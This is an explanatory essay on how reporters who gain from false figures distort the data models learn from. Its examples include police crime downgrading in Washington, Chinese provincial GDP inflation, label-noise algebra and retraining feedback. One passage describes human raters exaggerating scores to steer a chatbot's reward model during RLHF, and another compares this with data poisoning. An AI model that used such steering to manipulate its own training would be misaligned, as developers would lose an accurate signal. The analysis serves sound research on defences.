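# Learning from data supplied by reporters with incentives to misreport

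## What makes misreporting for reward different from ordinary error?

Machine-learning models learn from records, and the people who supply those records often have something to gain from what they report. Police chiefs judge district commanders by the crimes their officers record. Governments promote officials whose regions report growth, and pay some health insurers more for patients with more diagnoses. Some people who grade a chatbot's answers care a lot about what it will tell everyone else. Researchers study how misreporting for gain affects a model and what can be done about it. They draw on economics, the auditing of official statistics, and a branch of computer science known as strategic classification or incentive-aware machine learning.

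A *reporter* here is a person or organization that supplies data and is affected by them. *Misreporting* means recording a false value without changing the thing measured.

### A burglary that left the count

The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, D.C., publishes a daily count of nine kinds of felony. For the House Oversight Committee's *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), the committee's Republican staff interviewed eight of the department's district commanders, one of whom was under suspension. One commander recalled taking over a district and noticing that calls that came in as burglaries were listed in the internal report as unlawful entry and theft. The commander described cases such as a resident coming home to find the door open and the television gone, which is a burglary. The public count includes burglary but not unlawful entry, so the change in classification lowered the district's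 burglary figure.

The commanders had reason to welcome such an improvement. They had to answer for crime in their districts in front of colleagues five times a week, twice in person and three times by video. One agreed that people feared a transfer if the numbers went up, and another said that a rise in the nine published offences upset the chief more than a rise in other offences.

Suppose the city trains a model on these records to predict next week's burglaries in each neighbourhood, so that it can place patrols. The number of burglaries is the *label*, the outcome the model has to predict. The *features* are the inputs it predicts from, such as last month's burglaries, emergency calls and the day of the week. Developers fit the model to *training data*, past records that contain both features and labels, then check its predictions against *test data*, records they kept out of the fitting.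 The same officers, working under the same commander, supplied the labels, several of the features and the test data. A model can therefore pass its test by predicting *recorded* burglaries well, and nobody will notice the burglaries that officers recorded as something else.

How much of this happened in Washington is disputed. House Oversight Democrats' *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025) uses the same eight interviews to reach the opposite conclusion. In its extracts, commanders deny any pressure to downgrade offences and point out that classifications also change for honest reasons, such as a witness recanting or video turning up. Both documents are partisan and quote selectively. The department's own 554-page investigation is harder to dismiss. According to The Washington Times (2026), a captain admitted mislabelling crimes under "extreme pressure"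 from above, and investigators attributed 360 downgraded theft reports to him, all reclassified as an offence that the public count omits. A former commander who had reclassified 157 offences said he did so for accuracy. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, and disciplinary proceedings were still running when NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* appeared in July 2026.

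The investigators did not accuse the chief of ordering anyone to lower the numbers, though some commanders told the Republican staff that they had received such instructions. This disagreement matters little to the theory, because a boss who punishes bad figures gives subordinates a reason to make them look better even without an order.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two adages cover this ground, and people often quote them as if they were one.

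The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He worried that a government would notice a stable link between some quantity of money and the wider economy, start using it to guide policy, and find the link gone. The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities.

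Goodhart's law concerns the relationship between a measure and something else, which can break without anyone lying. If banks respond to a limit on one kind of lending by doing more of another, the old relationship will break even if every figure they file is correct. The law also doesn't specify how fast the relationship will break down or in which direction it will change.

Campbell's law is closer to the police case. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976, reprinted as Campbell, 2011), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the stronger the "corruption pressures" on it become, and the more it tends to distort the process it is meant to monitor. The indicator becomes less reliable, and the policing or teaching it measures also gets worse. Both effects are matters of degree, and Campbell did not conclude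 that such indicators are useless. In the same paper, he praised psychologists for recognising degrees of validity "between total worthlessness and utter perfection" and for critically using measures they knew to be partly biased.

Governments can have a political motive to misreport. In *Reforms as Experiments*, Campbell (1969) argued that a government that has committed itself in advance to the success of its reforms "cannot tolerate learning of failure". Washington's crime rate came under this kind of political pressure after Richard Nixon, as a presidential candidate in 1968, proposed the city as a proving ground for his anti-crime programme. In *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, Seidman and Couzens (1974) discussed how police manipulate crime statistics in response to such pressure. They quoted Campbell's warning that administrative records contain a "high degree of chaotic error and systematic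 bias".

Chaotic error and systematic bias are different problems, and neither adage helps much in telling them apart. Someone who trains a model needs to.

### Four sources of wrong or shifted data

| Source | Who causes it | Which way it pushes | Does it average out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | Anyone, by accident | No particular way | Mostly, if slips in both directions balance |
| Sabotage | Someone who wants the model to fail | Wherever it does most damage | No |
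| Misreporting for reward | A reporter who gains from a certain value | Towards the rewarded value | No |
| Genuine modification | Someone who changes the thing itself because the change pays | Towards the rewarded value | There is no error to average: the record is true |

Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries and 1,000 unlawful entries, and careless officers record 5% of each as the other. About 50 burglaries are recorded as unlawful entries and about 50 unlawful entries as burglaries, so the burglary count stays near 1,000. Random errors cancel like this only when the two flows are equal. With 400 unlawful entries, the burglary count would lose 50 and gain 20, ending at 970. If officers instead move 5% of burglaries out of the category because they are rewarded for doing so, and move nothing back, the count falls to 950. In general, a recorded figure is the true value plus bias plus noise.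 Averaging over *n* independent records shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√*n* but does not change the bias, so ten more years of such data would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure.

The bias can also vary between districts. One Washington commander described to the House Oversight Committee a public scolding after about thirteen robberies in roughly a day. A commander in that position has more to gain from downgrading crimes than one in a quiet district. If officers act on that incentive, misreporting will be heaviest where crime is highest, and the records will understate the differences between districts that a patrol model is meant to find.

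A single record seldom shows whether an error was honest or deliberate. In August 2025, a supervisor in Washington had three emergency calls logged under one case number, although they concerned three separate burglaries. A dispatcher questioned the instruction, and staff corrected the entry. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General's *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* (2026) treats this as a misunderstanding in which the supervisor thought the calls concerned one event, but a deliberate attempt to hide two burglaries would have produced the same record. The inspectors studied the department's controls and did not test whether individual records were true, which qualifies the statement in Fields (2026), *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, that they indicated no fraud or intent.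 A draft Justice Department report, as described in Fox 5 DC's *MPD crime data reportedly skewed amid 'culture of coercive fear'*, found both honest misclassifications and purposeful downgrades. Such data probably normally contain both.

Sabotage, which computer scientists usually call data poisoning, also involves deliberate falsehood, but a saboteur has no preferred value and will raise the burglary count on one street and lower it on the next if that wrecks the forecast. The commander doesn't want to wreck the forecast and may well depend on it. Misreporting for reward is easier to defend against in one respect, because a person who lies for a reward lies in a known direction, about the records the reward depends on, and only while the gain exceeds the risk. It is harder in another respect, because defences against poisoning commonly assume that the attacker controls a small minority of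 the records, while a reward reaches every reporter at once and they may all misreport.

People most often confuse misreporting with genuine modification, a real change in what is being measured, because both move the figures in the same direction at the same time. If a police commander sends out more patrols and burglars stay at home, the count falls because there are fewer burglaries, and an auditor who checked every file would find nothing wrong.

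People can respond to an incentive by making a real change that isn't useful. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025), a review of the field, separates "gaming" from improvement by whether the underlying outcome changes. A student who studies harder becomes a better candidate for college, but one who switches schools to gain a higher class rank does not. Similarly, a borrower who opens extra credit accounts to raise a credit score is no more likely to repay. But the student really did switch schools and the accounts really exist, so gaming in Podimata's sense includes a good deal that is not misreporting. The same is true of a police commander who moves detectives from offences that aren't counted to offences that are. The remedy in these cases is to choose better features and targets. Auditing the records won't help, because they are accurate.

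### Three kinds of stake

Misreporting for reward also varies with what the reporter stands to gain. In the simplest case, the reporter gains from the number itself. A police commander looks good when recorded burglary falls, whether or not anyone trains a model on the records. According to the inspector general's review of earlier research, staff who report crime have an incentive to influence the numbers whenever the crime data are also used to measure them. Washington's police department made this worse around 2013 when it disbanded an independent unit that had checked whether classifications matched the facts, and left the checking to district commanders and their supervisors.

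Other reporters gain from *the decision that a model makes about them*. The commander who described the vanishing burglaries also told the committee's staff, in a passage that the House Oversight Democrats quote, that a district that hides crime loses officers to other districts. A commander who underreports crime for the sake of the briefing therefore risks losing patrols. That risk alone doesn't show that the reports are honest, because the briefing may matter more to the commander.

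Podimata sets out the standard model of this kind of stake. A decision-maker announces a rule *f*. A person with true features *x* then presents features *x̂*, chosen to maximise

val(*x̂*; *f*) − cost(*x*, *x̂*),

that is, the value of the resulting decision minus the cost of the change. Say a loan is worth 1 to an applicant and each extra point of credit score costs 0.1. Nobody will pay for more than ten points. Applicants up to ten points short of the threshold climb to it, and those further down stay put. Raise the threshold and a different group of people starts climbing. The behaviour is a response to the rule, which means that the decision-maker can alter it by altering the rule. An insurer whose payments come from a formula that reads its patients' diagnoses is in much the same position. Podimata's review covers changes to features only, and leaves false labels to a separate line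 of work. It also notes that most of the theory lets people know the rule exactly, which they seldom do.

Other reporters want *the model to hold a certain view*. They matter most for chatbots, because of how developers train these models. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then commonly apply *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People called *raters* read two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developers use these picks to fit a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), where s_A and s_B are the two scores, so equal scores mean an even chance and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards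 answers that score well. The question and the two answers are the features and the rater's pick is the label, so the rater is a reporter. A small number of picks can affect the scores of many answers that no person will read.

The "true value" of a rater's label is the rater's honest judgement under the instructions, so no outside fact can verify it. A rater who wants to influence the result can have good reason to hide that judgement even if no payment depends on it. Suppose ten raters score an answer from 0 to 10 and the developer takes the average. Nine of them average 5, and the tenth thinks the answer deserves a 6 and wants the average to be 6. An honest 6 raises the average only to 5.1, while a 10 raises it to 5.5, so the rater gives a 10. If the others had averaged 8, the same rater would have given a 0 to pull the average down. The direction of the misreport depends on the other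 raters' scores, so a correction that assumes a constant bias will go wrong.

A remedy that works against one incentive can therefore be useless against another. Keeping the model's rule secret hampers the loan applicant, who needs the rule to work out how much to misreport, but not the commander, who needs to know only which offences the department counts. Replacing the average with the median, taken as a single middle score (say the fifth lowest of the ten), removes the tenth rater's reason to exaggerate. If the result is below 6 when the rater honestly gives a 6, giving a 10 would not raise it, and if the result is above 6, giving a 0 would not lower it. The median does nothing about the commander, because the chief reads the district's own figure before any model combines it with the others. Fines for false reports can deter the commander if someone can establish what happened in the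 house with the open door, but there may be no fact against which to check a rater's score.

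## How does misreporting change what a model learns?

A model that predicts a yes-or-no event, such as whether an incident was serious, normally produces a probability. With enough data and a flexible enough formula, that probability approaches the share of records with the same features that are labeled "yes". The model learns only from the records, so if reporters misstate labels for gain, it learns their reporting habits along with the event.

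### Hidden events

Let *p(x)* be the true probability that an incident with features *x* is serious, and *r(x)* the chance that an officer downgrades a serious incident of that kind. A record shows a serious incident only if one happened and the officer left it alone, so a well-fitted model learns

(1 − *r(x)*) · *p(x)*.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, use this equation for reoffending, where the records contain only the offences that led to an arrest. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give a more general version that allows for invented events too. If reporters record an event that did not happen with probability *s(x)*, the model learns

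(1 − *r(x)*) · *p(x)* + *s(x)* · (1 − *p(x)*).

Suppose 20% of incidents are serious in each of two police areas, A and B. Officers in B record them honestly, but officers in A, whose commander is under more pressure, downgrade 40% of the serious incidents. The model learns a serious-incident rate of 0.6 × 20% = 12% for A and 20% for B, so it ranks B as worse although the two areas are equally bad. A's true rate would have to reach 33% before the model ranked them equally.

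More records only make the model surer of the wrong figure: with 100,000 from A, the 95% confidence interval runs from 11.8% to 12.2%.

How common misreporting appears depends on the denominator. Of 1,000 incidents in A, 200 are serious and officers downgrade 80 of them, so they file 880 as not serious. The *misreporting rate*, the share of reports of the rewarded value that are false, is 80 in 880, or 9%. An auditor who pulls a "not serious" file at random will find nothing wrong ten times out of eleven, even though officers downgraded 40% of the serious incidents.

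When an event is rare, inventing cases can do more damage than hiding them. Suppose 2% of patients have a disease, and clinics that earn more for sicker patients add the diagnosis to 2% of healthy patients' records. The recorded rate nearly doubles, from 2% to 3.96%. Hiding 2% of the true cases instead would lower the rate only to 1.96%.

### When the ranking survives

Many users of a model care only about how it ranks cases. If officers everywhere hide the same share of serious incidents, the ranking stays right, because every predicted probability shrinks by the same factor. Fixed cut-offs still go wrong, because the predicted probabilities are too low. If 40% of serious incidents are hidden everywhere, a rule that acts on predicted probabilities above 50% will act only where the true probability is above 83%.

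Computer scientists classify label noise by what it depends on. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) distinguishes symmetric noise, where every label has the same chance of flipping, class-conditional noise, where the chance depends on the true label, and instance-dependent noise, where it also depends on the case's features. Misreporting for reward usually depends on both the true label and the features, since only one answer earns the reward and some reporters gain more from it than others.

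Menon and colleagues showed that if the chance of a label being flipped varies from case to case, but is the same in both directions and always below one half, the best classifier at a 50% cut-off is the same as for clean data. This guarantee holds for no other cut-off, and it is of little use here because reporters' incentives mostly produce errors in one direction.

Their result on rankings is more relevant. They prove that the ranking by risk survives if errors are most common in toss-up cases and if, as the true risk rises, the chance of hiding an event minus the chance of inventing one never rises. The first condition suits an annotator who struggles with hard cases. For reporters who only hide events, the second condition means they can't hide a larger share where events are more common. Police have the opposite incentive, since a commander with a bad week has more to hide. If 30% of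 incidents in one area are serious and officers hide half of them, the model learns a rate of 15%. If 20% are serious in a calmer area and officers hide a tenth of them, the model learns 18% and wrongly ranks the calmer area as riskier.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The more dangerous area still ranks higher if the ratio of its true risk to the safer area's is larger than the share of incidents recorded honestly in the safer area divided by the share in the more dangerous one. In this example, the first ratio is 1.5 and the second is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the ranking reverses. A hiding rate that rises slowly enough with risk doesn't change the ranking.

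*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) requires the two error rates to sum to less than 1 for every kind of case, so that the label always carries some information. The areas in the last example meet that requirement easily, but the ranking is still wrong. The paper's standard case of instance-dependent noise is a blurry X-ray, which a doctor is more likely to misread than a clear one. Nobody gains from the blur, so there is no reason to expect the errors to favour one answer.

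The damage also depends on whether the model can tell the areas apart. If it can't, it gives both A and B the average, 16%. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes a similar experiment on medical images. The experimenters relabelled 25% of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered labels, and tested them on clean ones. They found no significant loss of accuracy where a classifier could separate the groups only moderately well (an AUC below 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Above that, the models did worse on the underdiagnosed group the easier the groups were to separate. Deleting "area" from the features might therefore protect the ranking, but only if no other feature reveals the area, as a street name would in police data. The 16% would still be too low for both areas.

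A simulation based on Bogotá produced a result similar to the two-area example. The city's chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 residents across 19 districts, asking whether they have been victims of a crime and whether they told the police. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used the answers to simulate crimes and reports, then fitted a common type of hot-spot model to the reports. Predicted hot spots moved away from districts with a lot of crime and little reporting, towards districts with medium or high crime and more reporting. Reports were missing because victims never called the police, so the simulation supports the algebra but is no evidence about rewards. It was also a best case for the model, because the researchers generated the crimes with a formula similar to the one they fitted.

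*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulates policing in Baltimore. It treats recorded crimes as all crimes and applies one reporting probability to every neighbourhood, so it cannot show the effect of reporting differences between neighbourhoods. Its limitations section states that different probabilities would affect the results.

### Why the test doesn't notice

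As in the burglary example, the test records for the two areas are false in the same way as the training records. A serious incident appears in 12% of the test records from A, so the model looks perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events occur as often as it predicts. For this reason, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes a model's *risk*, which is its error rate against the truth, from its *disagreement rate*, which is its error rate against whatever source supplied the labels.

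With purely random noise, the disagreement rate is still a good guide to which model is better. Suppose a fraction *q* of labels flip at random and a model is wrong about the truth a fraction *e* of the time. It disagrees with the label when exactly one of the two is wrong, which happens with probability

*e*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *e*)*q* = *q* + (1 − 2*q*)*e*.

When fewer than half of the test labels are flipped at random, a model's measured error rate rises with its true error rate. If 10% of labels are flipped, a model with a true error rate of 5% has a measured rate of 14%, and one with a true rate of 15% has a measured rate of 22%, so the better model still ranks first.

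When misreporting is rewarded, a developer who compares models on the reported data can discard the more accurate one. For area A, one model might forecast the true 20% and another the false 12%. If both are scored by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better, the true forecast scores 0.112 on the officers' reports and the false one scores 0.106. On what actually happened, they would score 0.160 and 0.166.

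The same problem affects tests of fairness. Fogliato and colleagues re-examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, using data in which the label is rearrest. They supposed that white defendants really reoffended as often as the records show black defendants did, which would mean that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being caught. Under most assumptions about those people's risk scores, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than the recorded gaps. Their bounds also include cases in which a gap changes direction, and the recorded data cannot rule these out.

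A second measure can reveal the error. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicted doctors' diagnoses of diabetes from age, body mass index, and race and ethnicity. When researchers also counted patients with a positive blood test as having diabetes, they found that the model underestimated the risk for every group, most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race and ethnicity in the model could not make up for cases that no doctor had diagnosed.

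Without a second measure or further assumptions, a model can't recover the true count from the reported one. Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, point out that infinitely many pairs of true count and hidden share fit the same report. A reported rate of 12% could be a true rate of 20% with four in ten cases hidden, 15% with two in ten hidden, or 12% with none hidden. Checking a random sample of records against the facts would show which is correct.

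### Numeric labels

Many rewarded reports are numbers, such as a region's growth rate. Write the report as *y* + *v*, where *y* is the truth and *v* the distortion, and suppose an analyst fits a straight line to predict it from a feature *x*. If the true slope is *β*, the fitted slope tends towards

cov(*x*, *y* + *v*) / var(*x*) = *β* + cov(*x*, *v*) / var(*x*).

The last term is the slope from regressing the distortion on the feature. In *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*, Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989) derive the same result for any number of features. The bias in the coefficients equals the coefficients from regressing the distortion on all the features.

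Suppose a governor gains *w* for each extra point of reported growth, and the effort and risk of exaggerating by *v* points reduce the governor's total gain by *cv*²/2. The governor maximises *wv* − *cv*²/2 by choosing *v* = *w*/*c*. If *w* and *c* are the same for every governor, they all add the same amount, so a model fitted to their reports has too high an intercept but the correct slopes and ranking of regions. If the reward per point instead varies with a regional feature *x*, as *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*, the fitted slope on *x* is off by *w*₁/*c*.

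Let *x* be 1 for governors who are up for promotion and 0 for the rest, and let *w*₁/*c* be 2 points. Even if true growth is the same in both groups, the estimated effect in a regression of reported growth on *x* will be 2 points. A region with 5% true growth whose governor is up for promotion will rank above a region with 6% whose governor is not. In general, the slower of two regions ranks higher when its extra distortion exceeds the true difference in growth.

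The distortion can also depend on the truth. If weak performers exaggerate more, so that *v* falls by *k* points for each extra point of true growth, every slope shrinks by the fraction *k*. The order stays the same as long as *k* is below 1. Bound and colleagues found this pattern when they compared workers' survey answers with their employer's payroll records, even though the workers had no obvious reward for misreporting. The errors were negatively correlated with true earnings, enough to understate the effect of other variables on earnings by 10 to 17%.

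Hausman (2001) explains in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* that error in a numeric label is harmless under the classical assumption that it is unrelated to the true variables and to the regression's own error term. Economics textbooks often treat such error as harmless, but a reward that varies with the features breaks the assumption. For yes-or-no labels, even random error can bias the coefficients. Hausman cites simulations in which misclassifying as few as 2% of outcomes caused significant bias in large samples.

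*Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (Vishnubhatla, Wan and colleagues, 2026) models a county's reported disaster losses as the true losses plus an amount *α* wherever a bias is present, and lets the chance of bias vary with local conditions. The paper uses a constant *α* in its simulations but does not assume one for the real loss records. *α* would probably not be constant for rewarded reporters, because how much they misreport depends on what they gain from it.

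### Misreported features

Random error in a feature makes it look less important than it is. If *x* = *z* + *u*, where *z* is the true feature and *u* is unrelated noise, the fitted slope becomes

*β* · var(*z*) / (var(*z*) + var(*u*)).

Adding noise with a third of the variance of the true feature cuts the regression slope by a quarter. *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains that noise spreads out the feature's values without changing the outcome, and also shuffles the order of the cases.

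Reward-driven error can instead make the slope steeper. Suppose a lender predicts repayment from stated income, and every applicant who earns less than $60,000 overstates their income by half the gap to that figure. Someone who earns $40,000 claims $50,000, and someone who earns $20,000 claims $40,000. A true difference of $20,000 now looks like $10,000, so the slope of repayment on stated income doubles. If all applicants had added the same sum, the slope would have stayed the same, and if higher earners had added more than lower earners, it would have shrunk.

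The direction of the bias therefore depends on how people misreport, as *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* also concludes. In the payroll comparison by Bound and colleagues, the classical formula implied that using reported earnings as a feature would understate the effect of earnings by 15 to 30%. Because reporting errors tended to be more positive for low earners than for high earners, the understatement was probably only 8 to 24%.

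The distortion is worse if the people who exaggerate are also the most likely to default. Suppose honest applicants earn $40,000 and 90% of them repay, while desperate applicants earn $30,000, claim $50,000, and repay 70% of the time. Higher stated income then predicts default, even though higher true income predicts repayment. Hausman notes that the usual bounds on the true coefficient no longer exist when the error in a feature is related to the error in the outcome equation. Similarly, when insurers falsely add a diagnosis, its coefficient in a payment formula can rise or fall.

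For prediction, a distorted coefficient may still be the right one to use. The lender's model will keep predicting well as long as next year's applicants exaggerate in the same way as last year's, and replacing its coefficient with the true one could make the forecasts worse. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, found a related effect in public records that omit services people paid for privately. Under-reporting distorts both the fitted model and its predictions for new cases, and in their experiments the true coefficients sometimes gave less fair results than the biased ones. A model trained on false labels, however, learns to predict the wrong thing even if reporting habits never change.

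### Targets

Some reporters gain only if they reach a threshold. Podimata treats this as one of two standard kinds of reward; in the other, the gain grows with the model's score. Threshold rewards can leave a gap in the data just below the threshold and a cluster at it. Suppose 40 regions have true growth of 6.0%, 6.1% and so on up to 9.9%, the target is 8%, and governors will add up to one point if that gets them to the target. The ten regions between 7.0% and 7.9% all report 8.0%, as does the region that really grew by 8.0%, so eleven regions report 8.0% and none reports a figure from 7.0% to 7.9%. The other 29 regions report honestly.

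When a model is trained to predict reported growth, eleven regions have the same label, 8.0%, though their true rates differ by up to a point. Two regions that grew by 6.9% and 7.0% have labels 1.1 points apart. If reported growth is a feature instead, a report of 8.0% corresponds to true growth of 7.5% on average, while a report of 8.1% is accurate, so outcomes that depend on true growth will jump between the two. A single average bias would describe these data badly. If the label is whether a region met its target, 75% of regions are recorded as meeting it, but only 50% did.

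### Retraining

Developers retrain most models as new data arrive, and by then the model may have changed what people gain by misreporting. Suppose 20% of incidents in an area are serious every year, and headquarters judges the area's commander against the model's forecast. The commander wants to report a figure four points below the forecast, but hiding incidents is risky, so the reported figure ends up halfway between that goal and the truth. With a first forecast of 20%, the goal is 16% and the report is 18%. The retrained model forecasts 18%, and the next reports are 17%, then 16.5%. Forecasts and reports converge on 16%, where they match exactly even though a fifth of the serious incidents are missing every year. If hiding carried no risk, the commander would report the goal each time, and the reported figure would fall by four points a year until it reached zero.

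*Performative Prediction* (2020), which gives the general theory, calls a model *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that result from its use. Repeated retraining leads to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and the data don't respond too strongly to changes in the model. Without those conditions, retraining may never settle on one model. Stability gives little assurance that a model is accurate when reporters misreport, because the theory measures loss on the reported data. The 16% forecast is stable, but it would be just as stable if the commander had really reduced serious incidents to 16%, and in that case it would also be correct.

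Decisions based on the model can also change which events are recorded. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) shows how a model trained on crimes that officers discover can keep sending patrols to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Adding residents' reports weakens this loop but doesn't remove it. In the two-area example, patrols would go to B and discover more crime there, widening the gap in recorded crime that began with downgrading in A.

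Newer work identifies other ways retraining can fail. A lender never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that when a cut-off decides which labels the developer sees, retraining doesn't reach stability, and the model can end up arbitrarily far from one trained on everybody. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies people who react to predictions about them. In its worst case, people in the sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the reverse, so the model looks more accurate on the sample than it is on the population. But the paper also proves that retraining on the distorted sample can improve guarantees about the population.

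Developers sometimes save money by having the current model label the next round of training data. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, Xie and Zhang (2024) prove that, under their assumptions, this makes the share of applicants accepted rise every round, while the share who are qualified may fall. If human labels are scarce enough relative to the model's, the model eventually accepts everyone. Xie and Zhang assume that applicants make real changes that can improve their qualifications. Applicants who only misreported would gain acceptance without becoming more qualified, so the gap between the share accepted and the share qualified should be wider.

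## How far do officials and front-line staff distort the figures they are judged on?

Researchers measure misreporting by comparing reports with an *independent check*, a second measure of the same thing that the reporter can't alter. If none exists, they look at what happens to the reports when the reward changes or when a machine takes over the recording. The estimates range from almost nothing to more than a quarter of the reported figure, and some are much more certain than others.

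### Growth in Chinese provinces

In the late 1990s the Chinese Communist Party began to judge local officials partly on local economic development. These officials also have power over the people who measure it. Local statistical bureaus are formally branches of the National Bureau of Statistics in Beijing, but local governments fund them and promote their staff. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, once ran Liaoning province. In a 2007 American diplomatic cable quoted in Wallace's *Juking the Stats?* (2014), he called figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, "man-made". He preferred electricity use, rail freight and bank loans as measures of the economy.

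*A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2019) begins by comparing the sum of the provinces' reported GDP with the national figure. Statisticians in Beijing calculate the national figure from the underlying survey returns, supplemented with censuses, customs records and vehicle registrations, rather than by adding up the provinces' figures. The provinces' total was 4 to 6% below the national figure in the mid-1990s, overtook it after 2003, and stayed about 5% above it from 2006. This 5% is how much the national statisticians removed, which may be more or less than the provinces had added.

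Since 2003, the whole gap between the provinces' total and the national figure on the production side has been in industry. On the spending side, the gap is in investment, where the provinces' total exceeded the national figure by about 14% of GDP in 2015. Consumption figures, which come largely from household surveys, hardly differ. Chen and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the records are made. Industrial output at least has to be consistent with a firm's accounts. Local governments report investment project by project, and when Chen and colleagues wrote, nobody audited these reports or punished false ones.

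Chen and colleagues used value-added tax to test whether Beijing's correction was large enough. Most industrial firms paid the tax at 17%, and most of the revenue went to the central government, so a local government that invented taxable output would have had to hand over real money for it. If enforcement doesn't change, tax revenue should grow in step with true output. Between 2009 and 2016 industrial tax revenue grew by about 5.3% a year, 3.4 percentage points less than official industrial output. Industry is about a third of the economy, so correcting it lowers GDP growth by about 1.1 points a year. After similar corrections to trade and construction, they estimated that official growth for 2010–16, which was 11.5% a year before adjusting for inflation, was overstated by 1.8 points a year. This error remained in the national figure after Beijing's correction, which stayed about the same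 size while local exaggeration grew.

In a comment published with Chen and colleagues' paper, the economist David Dollar pointed out that China restored tax exemptions for some exports when the financial crisis hit in 2008, so tax revenue could have lagged behind output even if every output figure was correct. Dollar compared the tax-based result with that of the paper's second method, which fits a model to provincial industrial output before 2008, using measures such as electricity use, rail freight and trade, and then predicts the later years. The second method gives an overstatement of growth of only 0.6 points a year. Almost all of the disagreement comes from 2010 and 2011, when growth was overstated by 3.3 points a year according to the tax method but slightly understated according to the other. For 2012–16 the two methods give overstatements of 1.3 and 1.0 points, so a figure of about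 1 point a year in that period looks fairly secure.

Even the second method may underestimate the exaggeration, because local officials were already exaggerating before 2008. A model fitted to those earlier reports includes that exaggeration in the normal relationship between electricity and output, so the method measures only the increase since then.

For a model that compares regions, the differences between provinces matter more than the national average. By the tax method, the big coastal provinces of Guangdong and Zhejiang did not overstate their growth. In ten others, mostly in the north-east and the interior, both methods put the overstatement of 2015 GDP at 5% or more. Two of the ten, Liaoning and Inner Mongolia, later provided a rough test. After corruption cases against their leaders, they published new GDP figures about 22% and 11% lower than those of the year before. The tax method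 had put the overstatement at 9% and 15%, so it identified the right provinces, but its estimate was too low for Liaoning and too high for Inner Mongolia. The official revisions are an imperfect yardstick, since they include any real change over the year, and new leaders have a reason to write down what their predecessors reported.

Wallace asked whether officials exaggerate more when careers are at stake. For 30 provinces from 2000 to 2009, Wallace subtracted growth in electricity consumption from reported GDP growth, then compared years in which a province changed its governor or party secretary with other years. The gap was about 1 point wider in the years with a change, even after allowing for industrial growth and average income. Real economic growth should have raised electricity use too, which would have cancelled out much of the effect. The statistical support is thin, because most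 of the annual estimates pass only the 10% significance level, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap that large up to one time in ten.

Officials also have reasons to interfere with electricity figures. According to Quartz's *The shortcomings of electricity as the Chinese indicator of choice*, power company executives said they had been told not to report falls in usage. Some provincial leaders imposed blackouts before 2010 to meet energy-saving targets. A blackout that cuts electricity use by more than it cuts output widens Wallace's gap even if nobody manipulates the GDP figure.

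Wallace's result is also about timing, since a leader who moved some growth from one year's report to another's would produce the same pattern and leave the total about right. Good Authority's *China inflates its GDP statistics* similarly argues that figures can be unreliable around a change of leadership without being biased over the longer run.

Provincial leaders also have explicit growth targets. Good Authority's *Here's why it matters* describes a working paper that found very few provinces reported growth below their target and many reported growth just above it. Governors could produce this cluster either by fabricating figures or by rushing through real construction in December.

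### The fraud notices of 2026

In 2026 China's central authorities published a series of notices about officials caught falsifying figures. The most precise number is in a July notice about Changtai, a district of Zhangzhou in Fujian province, carried in Xinhua's *中央层面整治形式主义为基层减负专项工作机制办公室 中央纪委办公厅公开通报3起整治形式主义为基层减负典型问题* (2026). The "misstatement rate" for the output of the district's larger industrial firms from January to May 2026 was 28.28%. Officials had told some half-idle factories to report output no lower than a year earlier.

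This happened after a central party body had ordered a campaign against statistical fraud. The order was general, and the notice mentions no earlier instruction to Changtai itself. The notice also does not define the misstatement rate. If the rate is the false part as a share of *reported* output, true output was about 72 for every 100 reported, and the district overstated it by 39%. If the rate is a share of *true* output, the overstatement was 28%. If inspectors added overstatements and understatements together, the net overstatement was smaller.

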